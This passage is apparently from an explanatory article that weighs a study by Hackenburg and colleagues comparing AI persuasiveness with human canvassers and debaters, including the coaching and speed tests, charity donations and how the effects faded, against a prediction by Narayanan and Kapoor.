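| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did before coaching. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.1 to 6.1 points. Averages can hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, shifted opinions by four points less than the AI did.

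The coaching directly tested whether people can catch up by studying. For about eight hours, the debaters practised against the AI, saw how well their earlier conversations had gone, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

### Speed and simple tools

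The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote messages of about human length at human speed. The estimated difference between this version and the coached debaters was zero, with a 95% range of about 1.7 points either way. The full-speed AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12.

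The coached debaters were as persuasive per message as the AI, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. But they also say that speed matters little in most tasks, and it made a large difference in this one, which they had chosen themselves.

The experiments did not give people the simple tools that the prediction mentions. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared arguments could send far more claims in the same time. The results don't show how much of the four-point gap would remain with such tools.

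Text may also favor the AI over the human persuaders. Canvassers normally meet the public in person, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may be more persuasive, or less, face to face. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may still be less persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. Whether such a small lasting difference matters depends on how many such conversations people have and how close the vote or decision is.

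### Is a donation against the donor's interest?

The first three experiments show that AI can out-persuade experts in writing, but they do not test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because changing one's mind about a policy is not an action and need not harm anyone's interests.

The fourth experiment comes closer. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence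 is more reliable, with a 95% range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Most people would not describe a gift to a children's charity as against the donor's interest, though in a narrow financial sense it is. Someone who wants to help children and learns that a small sum can do so may be acting on their own values with better information. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that they meant persuading people to do things that are bad for them by their own standards, such as handing their savings to a fraudster.

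The sum was also tiny and came from a bonus participants had just received. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people gave.

A closer test would make the harm obvious. For example, researchers could offer participants a choice between £10 and £5, with no other reason to take the £5, and pay persuaders for every person who took it. They could also ask participants a month later whether they regretted the choice. An ethics committee might allow this with small sums, but the cases that worry people most involve losses that no researcher could impose.

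One finding suggests AI might do well in such a test. Participants were mostly unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Someone who can't recognise a false claim about immigration may not recognise one about an investment either. But people probably check claims more carefully when their own savings are at stake than when they discuss policy for a paid survey.

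Reeves dismisses forecasting as a test of what AI will do elsewhere, but tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful one. He writes in AGI Friday that he didn't believe two AI models' repeated claims that AI was already superhuman at persuasion.
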